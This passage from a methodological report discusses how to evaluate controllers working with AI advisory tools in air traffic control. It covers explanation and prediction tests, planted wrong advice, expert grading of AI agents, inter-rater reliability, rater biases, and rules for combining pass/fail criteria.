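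### Explaining and predicting what the system does

Researchers can score a controller's explanation of the automation only if they know the correct explanation. The TAPAS project shows why this is hard to establish for a trained network.

One of TAPAS's two prototypes helped with flow management, which staff do the day before the flights to prevent sectors from becoming overloaded. The software looked for sectors where demand would exceed 110% of capacity, then delayed flights on the ground or limited how high they could fly. A neural network made these decisions. A separate decision tree, trained to imitate the network, supplied the reasons for them, as well as arguments for different decisions.

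An operator who repeats the tree's reasons understands the tree, but she understands the network only in cases where the tree imitates it correctly. Before using such explanations to grade operators' answers, researchers should measure how often the tree and the network reach the same decision, and drop the cases where they differ. Even in the remaining cases, the tree's reasons may differ from the network's.

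*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) points out that most users can't follow the computations behind AI advice. Fair questions for operators therefore cover the factors the system takes into account, its assumptions and its goals. The controller in the descent example should know about the standard rate of descent but doesn't need to know how a network stores it.

Prediction is easier to score because researchers can compare the controller's answer with what the system does a moment later. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transparency, which means showing what the AI is doing and will probably do next, from explainability, which means conveying why. Prediction corresponds to transparency. Researchers could freeze the simulation just before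 a recommendation appears, as they do for awareness probes, and ask controllers which aircraft the system will move and how. The main papers on TAPAS, MAHALO and ARTIMATION report no such test.

A good prediction score can mislead if the system often does what the controller would have done. Suppose its advice matches her own choice in 14 out of 20 conflicts. She would predict 70% correctly by naming her own solution every time, even if she knew nothing about the system. Only the six conflicts where the advice differs from her choice test whether she understands it. If she predicts five of those six, she has learned how it works. Personalised advice therefore makes a system easier to predict without making people any better at predicting it when it departs from their habits.

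### Why accepting advice is not enough

TAPAS's other prototype dealt with conflicts between aircraft. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes real-time simulations of both prototypes with staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic provider. Each exercise lasted three days and covered three levels of automation. At levels 1 and 2, people initiated every action, with varying amounts of help from the software. At level 3, the software acted by itself and people monitored it.

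In the conflict exercise, controllers worked two high-altitude sectors of the Madrid control centre, one at a time and without a planner. The prototype ran alongside the operational Spanish system. The prototype displayed a table of conflicts predicted for the next ten minutes, with a ranked list of clearances for solving them. The designers left out separate explanations because they thought controllers would have no time to read them.

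The researchers used questionnaires, observation and debriefings, but don't report the number of participants or any scores. Controllers found the conflict tool easy to understand and its information sufficient, but would have preferred a single recommended solution. They had some reason to be critical of the recommendations, and asked for ones that respected each aircraft's limits and basic rules, such as descending a flight that already plans to descend. Yet they tended to accept clearances they disagreed with, as long as the clearances solved the conflict.

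People may accept advice they don't understand because they are short of time, trust the system because it worked before, think any safe solution will do, or want to help the researchers. Rejection is just as ambiguous. Cocchioni and colleagues report that participants turned down some valid solutions only because they didn't match their own way of working. The interface can also affect acceptance and rejection rates. In MAHALO's Italian trials, controllers could modify the advice but had no button to reject it.

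TAPAS's publicity emphasizes acceptance and explanations more than the main paper does. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* quotes the project's coordinator on "impressive user acceptance". After the flow management trials, SESAR JU announced that the feedback helped confirm explainability as a key element in developing trust. Valle and colleagues concluded that operators needed a system that worked well and could learn to trust it through use, and that explanations were mostly useful in training and certification. Similarly, the flow managers said they trust CASA, an existing Eurocontrol algorithm that allocates delays, because it solves the problem, even though they don't know how it reaches its decisions.

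This kind of trust may be reasonable, but it is limited to what people have experienced. Flow managers who have used an algorithm every day for years have seen it handle most situations they will meet, but controllers who have used a prototype for three days have seen very few of the situations in which it might fail.

The researchers made the conflict tool malfunction in some level 3 runs. Controllers noticed every time and took over, which Valle and colleagues had expected from well-trained people. This is the closest any of the three projects came to testing whether people catch the system's mistakes. But the paper doesn't describe what went wrong, how many runs there were or how long controllers took to notice. The type of malfunction matters because a system that stops issuing clearances is much easier to catch than one that issues a plausible clearance based on a false assumption.

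### Planting wrong advice

Researchers can test whether people rely on a system for good reasons by deliberately mixing wrong advice with right advice. For example, four controllers might each receive 20 advisories, 4 of which are wrong. Reliance is warranted when people accept the right advice and reject the wrong advice.

| Controller | Advisories accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
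|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |
| Ben | 16 of 20 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Carla | 16 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| David | 0 of 20 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |

Anna would score well on a measure of acceptance, but she followed every wrong instruction. Ben and Carla both accepted 80% of the advice, yet Ben caught three errors and Carla caught none, a difference that their acceptance rates don't reflect. David caught every error, but only because he rejected all the advice. Researchers therefore need to measure how often each operator rejects wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Only Ben rejected wrong advice far more often than right advice.

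Ben can evidently tell good advice from bad. If he had rejected four advisories at random, he would have had a 1.3% chance of catching at least three of the wrong ones. But four errors are too few to show how reliably he does so. Someone who catches only half of all errors in the long run would still catch at least three out of four 31% of the time.

Planting more errors would give a better estimate but make the test less realistic. When a fifth of the advice is wrong, people soon learn to check everything, which they may not do with a system that is wrong once a month. One compromise is to plant a single late error, as in the wind example, and recruit more controllers. Another is to run separate sessions, one with many errors to test whether controllers can recognise bad advice and one with a single late error to test whether they are still checking.

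Researchers also have to decide beforehand which advice is wrong. Advice is most clearly wrong when the aircraft would lose separation if the controller followed it and did nothing else, which researchers can confirm by running the traffic without a controller. Advice that is only inefficient or unusual belongs in a separate category, because good controllers will disagree about it.

Even Ben's result doesn't prove that he understands the automation. He may have worked out each conflict himself and refused whatever looked unsafe, and experts sometimes bypass a tool altogether. Researchers can ask for his reasons after the run. They can also plant some errors that follow from a known weakness of the system and others that don't. In the descent example, the tool might give bad advice about slow aircraft because it uses a standard descent rate, and equally bad advice elsewhere because the researchers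 altered a number. If Ben catches most of the errors about slow aircraft but few of the others, he probably knows the weakness. For a fair comparison, both kinds of error must be equally easy to see in the traffic.

MAHALO's findings suggest that a test could also include wrong advice that resembles a controller's own solutions and correct advice that differs from them. Controllers who judge advice by that resemblance will accept the first kind and reject the second. The test would have to use the solutions each controller gave in an earlier session, as MAHALO did, and include only controllers or conflicts for which those solutions were consistent.

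Planted errors can also help evaluate explanations. EASA's explainability objectives describe what users should receive, and an experiment can show how they use it. If controllers reject 60% of wrong advice with an explanation and 40% without, while rejecting the same share of right advice, the explanation has helped. If they reject less advice of both kinds, it has only made the system more persuasive. The MAHALO and ARTIMATION researchers reported no deliberately wrong advice, so an explanation that helped people judge the advice could have received the same ratings as one that merely reassured them.

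### Measuring the controller's state in CODA

The more recent CODA project tried to predict the controller's "mental model" during a run. CODA's *D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025) uses this term for the controller's workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance, whereas psychologists normally use it for a person's idea of how something works. Predicting these states doesn't show whether the controller understands the AI, because a controller could be calm, rested and alert but still completely wrong about it.

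CODA was designed to hand flights to an AI before the controller became overloaded. One program estimated which tasks she would have to do in the next five minutes. Another predicted her mental state from the expected traffic, using settings derived from an earlier exercise. An EEG headset with eight electrodes and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance measured her actual state. When the software predicted trouble, it proposed which flights the AI should take, two to five minutes before they entered the sector. In one mode, she had to approve the proposal. In the other, the system assigned the flights itself and she could take them back.

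The final validation took place in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025 with four controllers. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, while predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate. Vigilance and awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Workload did not change significantly, although an earlier CODA announcement had listed it among the improvements. Because only four controllers took part, these results are at most a first indication.

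Bonelli partly attributes the unchanged workload to the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Understanding the AI would have mattered here, because a controller who can't predict what it will do with a flight has to check that flight more often, and may save little work by handing it over.

The project assessed trust and explainability with questionnaires, and controllers described the way CODA allocated flights as logical and efficient. The interface also displayed why the system had intervened. However, the "AI" that managed the flights was a human controller at another console, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz. This is a sensible way to test an idea before building the software, but it can't show whether people understand a real AI. The four controllers could only learn how another controller behaves, and had no chance to see the odd mistakes that software makes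 and people don't.

### What carries over to newer systems

The AI systems in TAPAS, MAHALO and ARTIMATION all date from before 2025 and are now outdated. MAHALO's difficulty in learning a controller's style from 36 conflicts, for instance, is weak evidence of what a current model could learn. The results about people are less specific to the technology. A controller's rating of her own understanding will probably depend on how much she agrees with the advice, whatever software produced it.

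HAIKU, a later European project, has used the guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION to design an assistant for people who coordinate drones and air taxis over cities. Cocchioni and colleagues described it in 2023 as at an early stage. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes simulations held in March 2025 to study how controllers interact with explainable AI, and how much they trust it, when they run an airport tower remotely.

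JARVIS, like MAHALO, deals with conflicts between aircraft. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight controllers with more than ten years' experience worked over three days under three conditions: with a conflict detection tool alone, with the tool and advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with the tool and advice based on expert judgement. JARVIS included a condition without advice, which MAHALO did not, so it can show more directly whether advice improves performance. To learn whether controllers also know when to distrust the advice, the researchers would have to include some wrong advice of both kinds and compare how much of each kind the controllers reject.

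## Expert ratings after the run

A controller may answer every probe correctly, reject all the wrong advice and still handle the traffic badly. Researchers therefore also ask experts to judge the run as a whole.

In over-the-shoulder rating, an instructor or supervisor stands behind the controller, takes notes and fills in a form when the run ends. In replay scoring, experts watch a recording later, so several can score the same run. Some write reports explaining each grade. In a structured debriefing, the team asks every participant the same prepared questions, often while replaying moments from the run. Participants may also say whether they find the system acceptable, meaning they would be willing to work with it in their own control room.

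Experts who took part in the run know the reasons for their actions, which expert observers have to guess. If a controller left two converging aircraft alone for three minutes, only she can say whether she had a plan or had forgotten them. But she can't report a conflict she never saw, and she is judging her own work. An observer may see the conflict she missed and can compare her with other controllers. Participants' ratings of acceptability are therefore good evidence of whether controllers would use a system, but weak evidence of whether it is safe.

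### Grading AI agents like trainees

In a January 2026 study by Carvell and colleagues at NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, expert observers graded AI agents using the scheme that NATS uses for trainee controllers.

New trainees at NATS take a five-month Basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors grade the trainees on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. UK regulations set the objectives behind these grades. Instructors can assess 39 of the objectives in practical exercises, but the rest, such as knowledge of aviation law, need written or oral exams.

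The researchers adapted the scheme for machines over a year, in 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors. They kept the first four competencies. They left out communication because the agents send instructions through software, and human factors because it covers matters such as a student's attitude to training. They also simplified some of the remaining tasks. For example, they fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, and developers can switch off the wind for an agent that can't handle it.

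Developers can practise with the training exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. Each agent controls traffic in three exam runs of 30 minutes. An instructor watches and writes a report on each run, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

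The scheme has no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated slip will rarely fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may. Instructors can also give credit for a good solution that nobody predicted, which is harder in a method like OPAS, where experts list the expected actions beforehand. However, this freedom makes the result depend more on who is judging.

### No separation lost, safety unsatisfactory

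The researchers tested the rule-based agent Hawk and a second agent, Falcon, which plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting the waypoints and levels, looking for a set of paths that is safe and efficient. The assessor gave these final grades:

| Agent and exam date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
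| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It did worse on controlling, where it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach.

In its first exam, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The assessor also doubted that Hawk considered the bigger picture. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it prioritized exit levels, identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor noted the better planning. The developers would not have known what to change from a grade alone. But Carvell and colleagues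 describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk may have faced the same traffic twice. If it did, some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic.

Safety remained unsatisfactory even though no aircraft lost separation. The assessor wrote that Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise but had not ensured safety in several situations. Hawk also had no losses, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

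NATS teaches that ensuring separation means giving clearances that stay safe without further instructions, even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. Suppose an agent predicts that two aircraft at the same level will pass 6 nautical miles apart, and leaves them alone. They do pass 6 miles apart, so no loss of separation is logged. But with a slightly stronger wind they might have passed 4 miles apart, and the agent had done nothing to prevent that. An instructor would mark it down for relying on its prediction. Both agents would have had a perfect record under a simple count of losses of separation, such as the one DLR used.

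The instructors' standard would matter even more if a person had to supervise the agent. Suppose an AI clears an aircraft to climb through another's level, planning to turn it away two minutes later, and then fails after one minute. The supervisor must then resolve a conflict she may not know about. If the AI had ensured separation with every clearance, she would have time to work out what was going on.

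The study tested the agents Hawk and Falcon without human supervision, so it validates a way of judging air traffic control, but not a way of judging a human-AI pair. The grades can't be applied to a pair unchanged, because if the AI handles the traffic perfectly while the controller isn't paying attention, an instructor who grades only the traffic will mark everything as fully achieved. Instructors would also need to grade competencies such as checking the AI's clearances and taking over flights in good time. The two competencies that the researchers left out, communication and human factors, would probably be a good place to start.

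### Whether the exam stayed the same

The agents took their exams in the London researchers' simulator, while trainees use the college's own. If aircraft climbed faster in one simulator than in the other, a conflict that the college had designed into an exercise might not occur.

To compare their simulator with the one the trainees had used, the researchers fed it the clearances that trainees had issued in 46 runs of the three exam exercises. They left out aircraft that never entered the sector or that had received types of clearance the agents don't use. The flight paths in the two simulators differed on average by 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically, depending on the exercise.

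Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet because smaller differences were unlikely to change the planned conflicts. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within these limits. The researchers checked the rest by hand to make sure they neither created nor removed a conflict.

This is good evidence that the agents faced the same problems as the trainees, but it doesn't show that either simulator matches real traffic. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out what evidence the London simulator would need for its various uses, and say they do not yet claim to have assured it for those uses.

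### How closely the instructors agreed

A different instructor might have given the agents different grades. To find out how much this mattered, Carvell and colleagues asked college instructors to score replays of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently.

The researchers report two measures of inter-rater agreement. Spearman's rho compares the order in which two people rank the same runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. The average was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.64.

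To calculate W, researchers convert each instructor's scores to ranks and add up the ranks that each run received. If the instructors agree, some runs will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals will be similar. The formula, when there are no tied ranks, is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of instructors, n is the number of runs, and S is found by taking each total's distance from the average total, squaring it and adding up the squares. Suppose three instructors rank four runs from best (1) to worst (4):

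| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 3.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 3.5² = 29. With m = 3 and n = 4, W = (12 × 29) / (9 × 60) = 0.64, the same value as in the study. All three instructors ranked A above C and D, but they disagreed about which run was best and which was worst.

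A given W is stronger evidence of agreement when more instructors rate the runs. If m instructors ranked the runs at random, W would average 1/m, which is 0.33 for three instructors and 0.14 for seven. Carvell and colleagues checked for chance agreement by shuffling the instructors' scores many times, and the resulting W values were clearly different from the W for the actual scores.

A value of 0.64 therefore suggests that the instructors had a common idea of good controlling. It also supports rankings based on a whole panel. If two instructors' scores typically correlate at 0.59, the average of seven instructors' scores has a reliability of about 0.91, by a standard formula. A single instructor's score has a reliability of only 0.59, which is too low to separate two runs of similar quality. In the agents' own exams, one instructor observed each run and the assessor moderated the results,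 so small differences between Hawk and Falcon shouldn't count for much. The verdict on safety is stronger because it rests on several errors that the assessor described.

W also doesn't reflect differences in strictness. If Ben marked every run one grade lower than Anna did, their rankings would be identical, although he might fail an agent that she would pass. Carvell and colleagues therefore calculated the intraclass correlation as well, in a form that does account for these differences, and got similar results. They also found that instructors scored agents as consistently as they scored trainees, even though a machine might control traffic in ways the instructors had never seen.

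The instructors all teach at the same college, so they may share blind spots. Falcon's unsatisfactory grade for controlling could partly reflect their dislike of unfamiliar methods. That dislike may be reasonable if human controllers will have to follow what the agent is doing, but less so otherwise.

### The FAA's trained raters

The FAA had gone much further in training its raters. *Measuring Air Traffic Controller Performance in a High-Fidelity Simulation* (Manning, 2000) describes a study from the summer of 1997 in which 107 working controllers from 14 control centres came to Oklahoma City. The FAA wanted to check some simpler performance measures that it was using to develop selection tests for new controllers.

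The controllers spent a day and a half learning an invented sector, with a written test and eight practice scenarios. The next day they worked seven graded scenarios, each with about 30 minutes of traffic.

The 14 raters were experienced controllers and instructors who arrived about three weeks before the study. To prepare, they controlled the practice traffic, rated one another, watched colleagues make scripted errors and wrote down rules for doubtful cases. In the study, each rater marked errors on a checklist during the run, then scored the controller from 1 to 7 on overall performance and on seven skills, such as maintaining separation and coordinating. The organisers assigned raters at random before each scenario, but tried to avoid pairing them with controllers they had trained or who came from their own centre.

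For 24 of the controllers, two raters watched each run. The reliability of their average score ranged from 0.83 for attention and situational awareness to 0.95 for separation, which corresponds to roughly 0.71 to 0.90 for a single rater. This suggests that thorough training helps, although some of the agreement comes from the raters' rules. Under these rules, one operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to provide the required separation, limited the controller's separation score to 2 out of 7, and two errors limited it to 1.

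The raters' rules also resemble the NATS standard for safety. The raters recorded an operational error when a controller gave a clearance that relied on procedures instead of radar and did not guarantee separation, even if the controller corrected it before the aircraft came too close.

Manning and her colleagues then examined whether other measures could replace the raters' overall score. They used the seventh scenario, which was the hardest, and the 104 controllers with complete data.

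| Measures used to predict the overall score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Computer measures, such as changes of level and data entries | 10% |
| Computer measures and the number of actions left undone at the end | 17% |
| Raters' counts of operational errors and unauthorised entries into other airspace | 37% |
| Raters' full checklist | 43% |
| Checklist and computer measures | 50% |
| All measures | 51% |

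Experts probably see a great deal that a log leaves out, but the comparison behind these figures favours the checklist. The same person filled in the checklist and gave the overall score, under rules that connected the two. The computer measures were also crude, because the simulator recorded aircraft positions only once a minute. A modern log would give a fairer comparison.

The raters counted an average of 0.78 operational errors per controller in this scenario, while the computer counted 0.12, and the two counts were not significantly related. The computer count excluded arrivals at one airport, where the software had raised false alarms, and could not include errors that didn't show up on radar. But the raters also missed some errors that the computer detected. Researchers who use both measures therefore need rules for settling disagreements between them.

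The ratings reflected something more lasting than one day's performance. A score based mainly on them correlated at 0.61 with a computer-based test of controllers' judgement and at 0.40 with ratings from the controllers' supervisors and colleagues. The second correlation is only moderate, but the supervisors and colleagues were rating ordinary work, while the simulation ratings covered a hard day in an unfamiliar sector.

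### What raters see in a replay

Experts tend to agree more about a whole performance than about its details. *The Federal Aviation Administration's Radar Training Facility and Employee Selection and Training* (Boone, Van Buskirk and Steen, 1980) reports a study of 48 student controllers in which pairs of instructors sometimes watched the same run and each listed the errors. Only about 30% of the errors on the two lists matched. Sometimes one instructor had missed an error or didn't consider it an error, and sometimes the two gave the same error different names. The reliability of their overall assessments was higher, at about 0.57.

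Replays let more people judge the same run. Sollenberger, Stein and Gromelski (1997), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form*, trained six supervisors and training specialists for most of a week, then had them score 20 one-hour recordings. The raters saw a replay of the radar screen next to a video of the controller, and heard the radio calls. The reliability of their overall scores was 0.90, but for particular skills it ranged from 0.90 down to 0.01, with the lowest figure for noticing when a pilot departed from an instruction. Catching an AI's mistakes is a similar skill, so observers' ratings of how well someone does it may also be unreliable. Planting errors and timing the response is likely to work better than asking observers for a score.

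The recordings showed only four controllers, so the overall figure may also be high because the raters had formed a settled opinion of each one.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *The Development and Evaluation of a Behaviorally Based Rating Form* (Vardaman and Stein, 1998), nine supervisors scored 15 recordings of high-altitude traffic. Overall reliability was only 0.65 this time. The raters were more consistent with their own earlier scores than with one another's.

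Some of the trouble came from the replays, which did not show the levels that controllers had entered into the computer or how they had moved the aircraft labels to keep them readable. Two simulated pilots had to make these changes by hand during each replay so that the raters wouldn't mark controllers down for omitting them. The raters also refused to score how well controllers marked their paper flight strips, because the strips weren't readable on the video. Researchers who plan to replay runs with an AI tool should record everything the tool displayed. Otherwise, the experts can't tell whether a controller ignored a warning or never received one.

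Agreement also depended on which condition the supervisors were rating. The reliability of the overall score was 0.67 for traffic on direct routes but 0.10 for traffic under ordinary procedures. One possible reason is that the controllers performed more alike under ordinary procedures. If one rater scores four runs 6, 6, 7 and 6, and another scores them 6, 7, 6 and 6, their scores never differ by more than a point, yet the correlation is negative. Low reliability in a validation study with equally skilled professionals may therefore mean that their performance differed little. Researchers can check this by reporting how far apart the raters' scores were, as well as how they correlated.

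### Good reasons to disagree

Even well-trained experts may disagree because they value different things. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014), in *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, showed 18 airline pilots a filmed simulator flight in which the crew had just abandoned a landing in bad weather. The captain wanted to try again, but the first officer was worried about fuel and preferred another airport. The pilots worked in pairs, and the pairs' ratings of the captain varied widely even though they could justify them. Roth and colleagues suggest that trainers might use such differences as material for discussion. They also cite a study in which three years of training improved agreement among flight instructors very little.

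The FAA's results show that raters can agree much more when they have detailed rules. But writing good rules requires understanding the work, and few controllers have worked with an AI that issues clearances. If half of the experts praise a controller for overruling the AI and the other half criticise her for it, averaging their scores would hide this disagreement, which is the most useful result. The researchers should report both sets of reasons, and may have to decide what they expect of a controller supervising the AI before they run the test again.

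Roth and colleagues also paired pilots of the same rank, so that nobody would defer to a senior colleague, and asked them to write down their own views before talking. Both precautions would suit a debriefing, because a team that starts with open discussion may hear mostly what the most senior controller thinks.

### Biases and remedies

If a controller makes a good general impression, raters may give her high scores for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the FAA's 1997 study, the correlations between scores for the seven skills ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. These correlations do not prove that the raters were biased, because controllers who are good at one part of the job may also be good at the others. But because the seven scores were so similar, they add little information to a single overall rating. A high score for situational awareness would be poor evidence that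 a controller knew what was going on, because it might mostly reflect how tidily she handled the traffic.

Leniency is easier to deal with. Suppose Ben scores everyone a point higher than Anna does. If he rates all the runs with an AI tool and she rates all the runs without it, the tool will seem to improve performance by a point. If each of them rates half of the runs in each condition, the difference cancels out. Training and written definitions for each score also help, partly because experts otherwise tend to apply a standard based on their own experience and the habits of their workplace, which Sollenberger and colleagues call "my standard". But Vardaman and Stein found signs that raters' personalities were related to the scores they gave, and doubted that a week of training could overcome this.

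Hindsight affects anyone who knows how a run ended. In the example of the AI with the outdated wind forecast, a rater who knows that the two aircraft will come too close will watch them from the start, and may think that any competent controller would have seen the problem. But the controller had 20 other aircraft to watch and no reason to pick out those two. Raters also excuse risky clearances when nothing came of them. The NATS standard guards against this by having raters consider what could have happened.

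Researchers can reduce hindsight bias by stopping the replay before the outcome is clear and asking the raters to judge what the controller has done so far. They should choose raters who did not help write the scenario and show them some runs in which nothing goes wrong, so that the raters can't assume every pair of converging aircraft is a planted conflict.

Knowing which condition they are rating can also bias experts. Someone who fears that AI will replace controllers may look harder for faults when the tool is on, and someone who helped design it may overlook them. A rater watching over the controller's shoulder will almost certainly notice the tool. Researchers can hide it in a blind replay by showing every run on the same plain radar display, removing anything that identifies the controller or the tool, and mixing the conditions in random order.

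Carvell and colleagues came close to this when they mixed replays of trainees and agents, but they don't say whether the instructors knew which was which. In the agents' own exams, the instructors almost certainly knew they were grading a machine, because the researchers had briefed them on how the scheme differed from the one for trainees.

Hiding the labels may not keep raters blind to the condition, since an agent like Falcon has a recognisable style. Researchers can test this by asking the raters to guess the condition after each replay. With 20 replays, half of them with the AI, a rater guessing at random would get about 10 right, and 15 or more only 2% of the time. If most raters score that high, the replays aren't blind.

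Blinding also removes evidence, because raters who can't see the AI's advice can judge the traffic but not how well the controller used the advice. One solution is to have one panel score the traffic blind and another see the whole screen and judge how the controller worked with the AI. Participants always know whether they had the tool, so their ratings of its acceptability will reflect their hopes and fears about it as well as what happened.

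## Combining expert judgement with objective measures

A finished study leaves a team with logs, probe answers, responses to planted errors and expert ratings, and they seldom all agree. Suppose twelve controllers work with and without an AI that recommends clearances. The team set its criteria beforehand and got these results with the AI:

| Evidence | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | None | None |
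| Controllers who corrected a planted conflict within 120 seconds | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Wrong advisories rejected | At least 75% | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Average awareness score, from 0 to 5 | At most 0.3 lower than without the AI | 3.9, against 4.0 without it |
| Instructors who would accept the system | At least 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Whether the AI passes depends on how the team combines these results.

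### Every criterion must pass

If the team requires a pass on every criterion, the AI fails, because one controller was late and people accepted too many wrong advisories.

Control-room specialists debated this rule in 2015 at a workshop of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. In a paper collected in NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), Thomas Elsner argues that every crew must meet every performance criterion. If the criteria describe safe operation, a crew that misses one has shown that operation can be unsafe, and other crews' good results don't change that. Elsner would limit any redesign to the kind of situation in which the crew failed. An NRC licensing document similarly requires the applicant to meet the criteria for each test scenario, either the first time or after fixing the failures.

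The rule is clear and stops anyone from trading safety for convenience, but each added criterion makes an adequate system more likely to fail. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. With twenty criteria, the chance falls to 36%. Teams can avoid this by setting few or loose criteria. Elsner warns against trivial criteria as well as ones that are too strict or too numerous.

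Retesting makes a poor system more likely to pass by chance. A system with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if nobody fixes anything. After a failure, the team should therefore retest with new controllers and a different scenario of the same difficulty.

Elsner thinks the rule needs no statistics. That is reasonable for a failure, but twelve passes out of twelve would still be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Robert Fuld of Westinghouse, which designs reactors, likewise argued at the workshop that failing a safety criterion proves a design is not yet adequate, while passing only corroborates its adequacy (NEA, 2021).

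### Measures decide and experts explain

A team can instead base its verdict on a few objective measures and ask experts only to explain the results. Elsner also favours this. He would call the control room validated once crews do their tasks effectively and on time, and would use awareness scores only to understand why things went well or badly. He doubts that anyone can say what level of awareness is unacceptable when performance is good.

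Anyone can recompute an objective result, and instructors' enthusiasm can't change a failing one. But the log covers only what the team chose to measure. The AI agents that NATS examined never lost separation, yet the assessor found that they had not always ensured it. O'Hara and colleagues, writing for the NRC, add that skilled operators can often compensate for a poor design. The plant stays within its limits while the operators are overloaded or losing track, and the problem appears only when they can no longer compensate. An AI can also perform well while its supervisor pays little attention, so the supervisor's awareness should have its own criterion whenever they may have to take over. Participants at the NEA workshop discussed whether measures of human performance should be pass/fail or diagnostic, and did not agree.

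Objective measures also contain more judgement than they appear to. Nathan Lau of Virginia Tech points out in the NEA papers that experts' judgements are often embedded in performance data without the analysts knowing. In the planted conflict, experts chose when the clock started. If they had started it ten seconds later, the late controller might have passed.

### Experts decide with the measures before them

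Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden project told the workshop that no universal formula can determine whether a control room is acceptable. According to NEA, Skraaning thinks the scores must first be checked against criteria, but compares the final decision to a trial or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* proposes building such an argument from repeated evaluations of early prototypes, so that less depends on a final test.

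An expert panel can use details that a formula leaves out. It might learn that the late controller lost 20 seconds because a simulated pilot misread the script. It might also notice that all six wrong advisories that people accepted concerned slow-descending aircraft. The developers could then correct that weakness or stop the AI from advising on such flights.

Different expert panels might reach different verdicts from the same evidence, and a panel with a deadline can explain away almost any failure. A sensible compromise is to let experts reject a system that has met its safety criteria, but not approve one that has missed them. If they think the simulator caused a missed criterion, the team should repeat the run. Experts who reject a system that met its criteria should have to name the event that worries them, so that the team can test whether the danger is real or the experts merely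 dislike an unfamiliar way of working.

### A weighted score

Another method is to convert every result to a score out of 100 and add them up. Suppose the team gives losses of separation a weight of 30%, the planted conflict and the wrong advisories 20% each, and awareness and the instructors' opinion 15% each. The AI scores

0.30 × 100 + 0.20 × 92 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 78 + 0.15 × 80 = 86.

It passes easily with a pass mark of 75. It would still pass, with a score of 76, if only 5 of the 12 controllers had corrected the planted conflict in time, because the other results would make up for that result.

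Weighted scores are useful for choosing between prototypes because a team must state what it values most to set the weights. They are a poor way to approve a system that people's lives depend on. Requiring a minimum score on each safety measure would prevent the worst trade-offs, but approval would then depend mostly on those minimums rather than on the weighted score.

### Testing whether awareness is "no worse than" before

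The average awareness score fell by 0.1, within the permitted 0.3. But with only twelve controllers, the true drop could be larger, so the team needs a non-inferiority ("no worse than") test.

Each controller worked both ways, so the team calculates the change for each one. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, meaning that they typically differ from the average by about half a point. The uncertainty of the average, its standard error, is 0.5/√12 = 0.144. For twelve people, a one-sided 95% lower bound lies 1.796 standard errors below the average:

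−0.1 − 1.796 × 0.144 = −0.36.

The data are therefore compatible with a fall of 0.36, which is more than the team permits, so the team has not shown that awareness is adequate. But a careless report could use an ordinary significance test to say that the AI had "no significant effect on awareness", because the average is only 0.69 standard errors from zero and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. DLR's single-controller study reported several of its measures this way.

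O'Hara and colleagues recommend that a team assume performance is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. They warn that if the team assumes the opposite, a small or noisy study makes approval more likely. A developer could then improve its chances of approval by recruiting fewer controllers.

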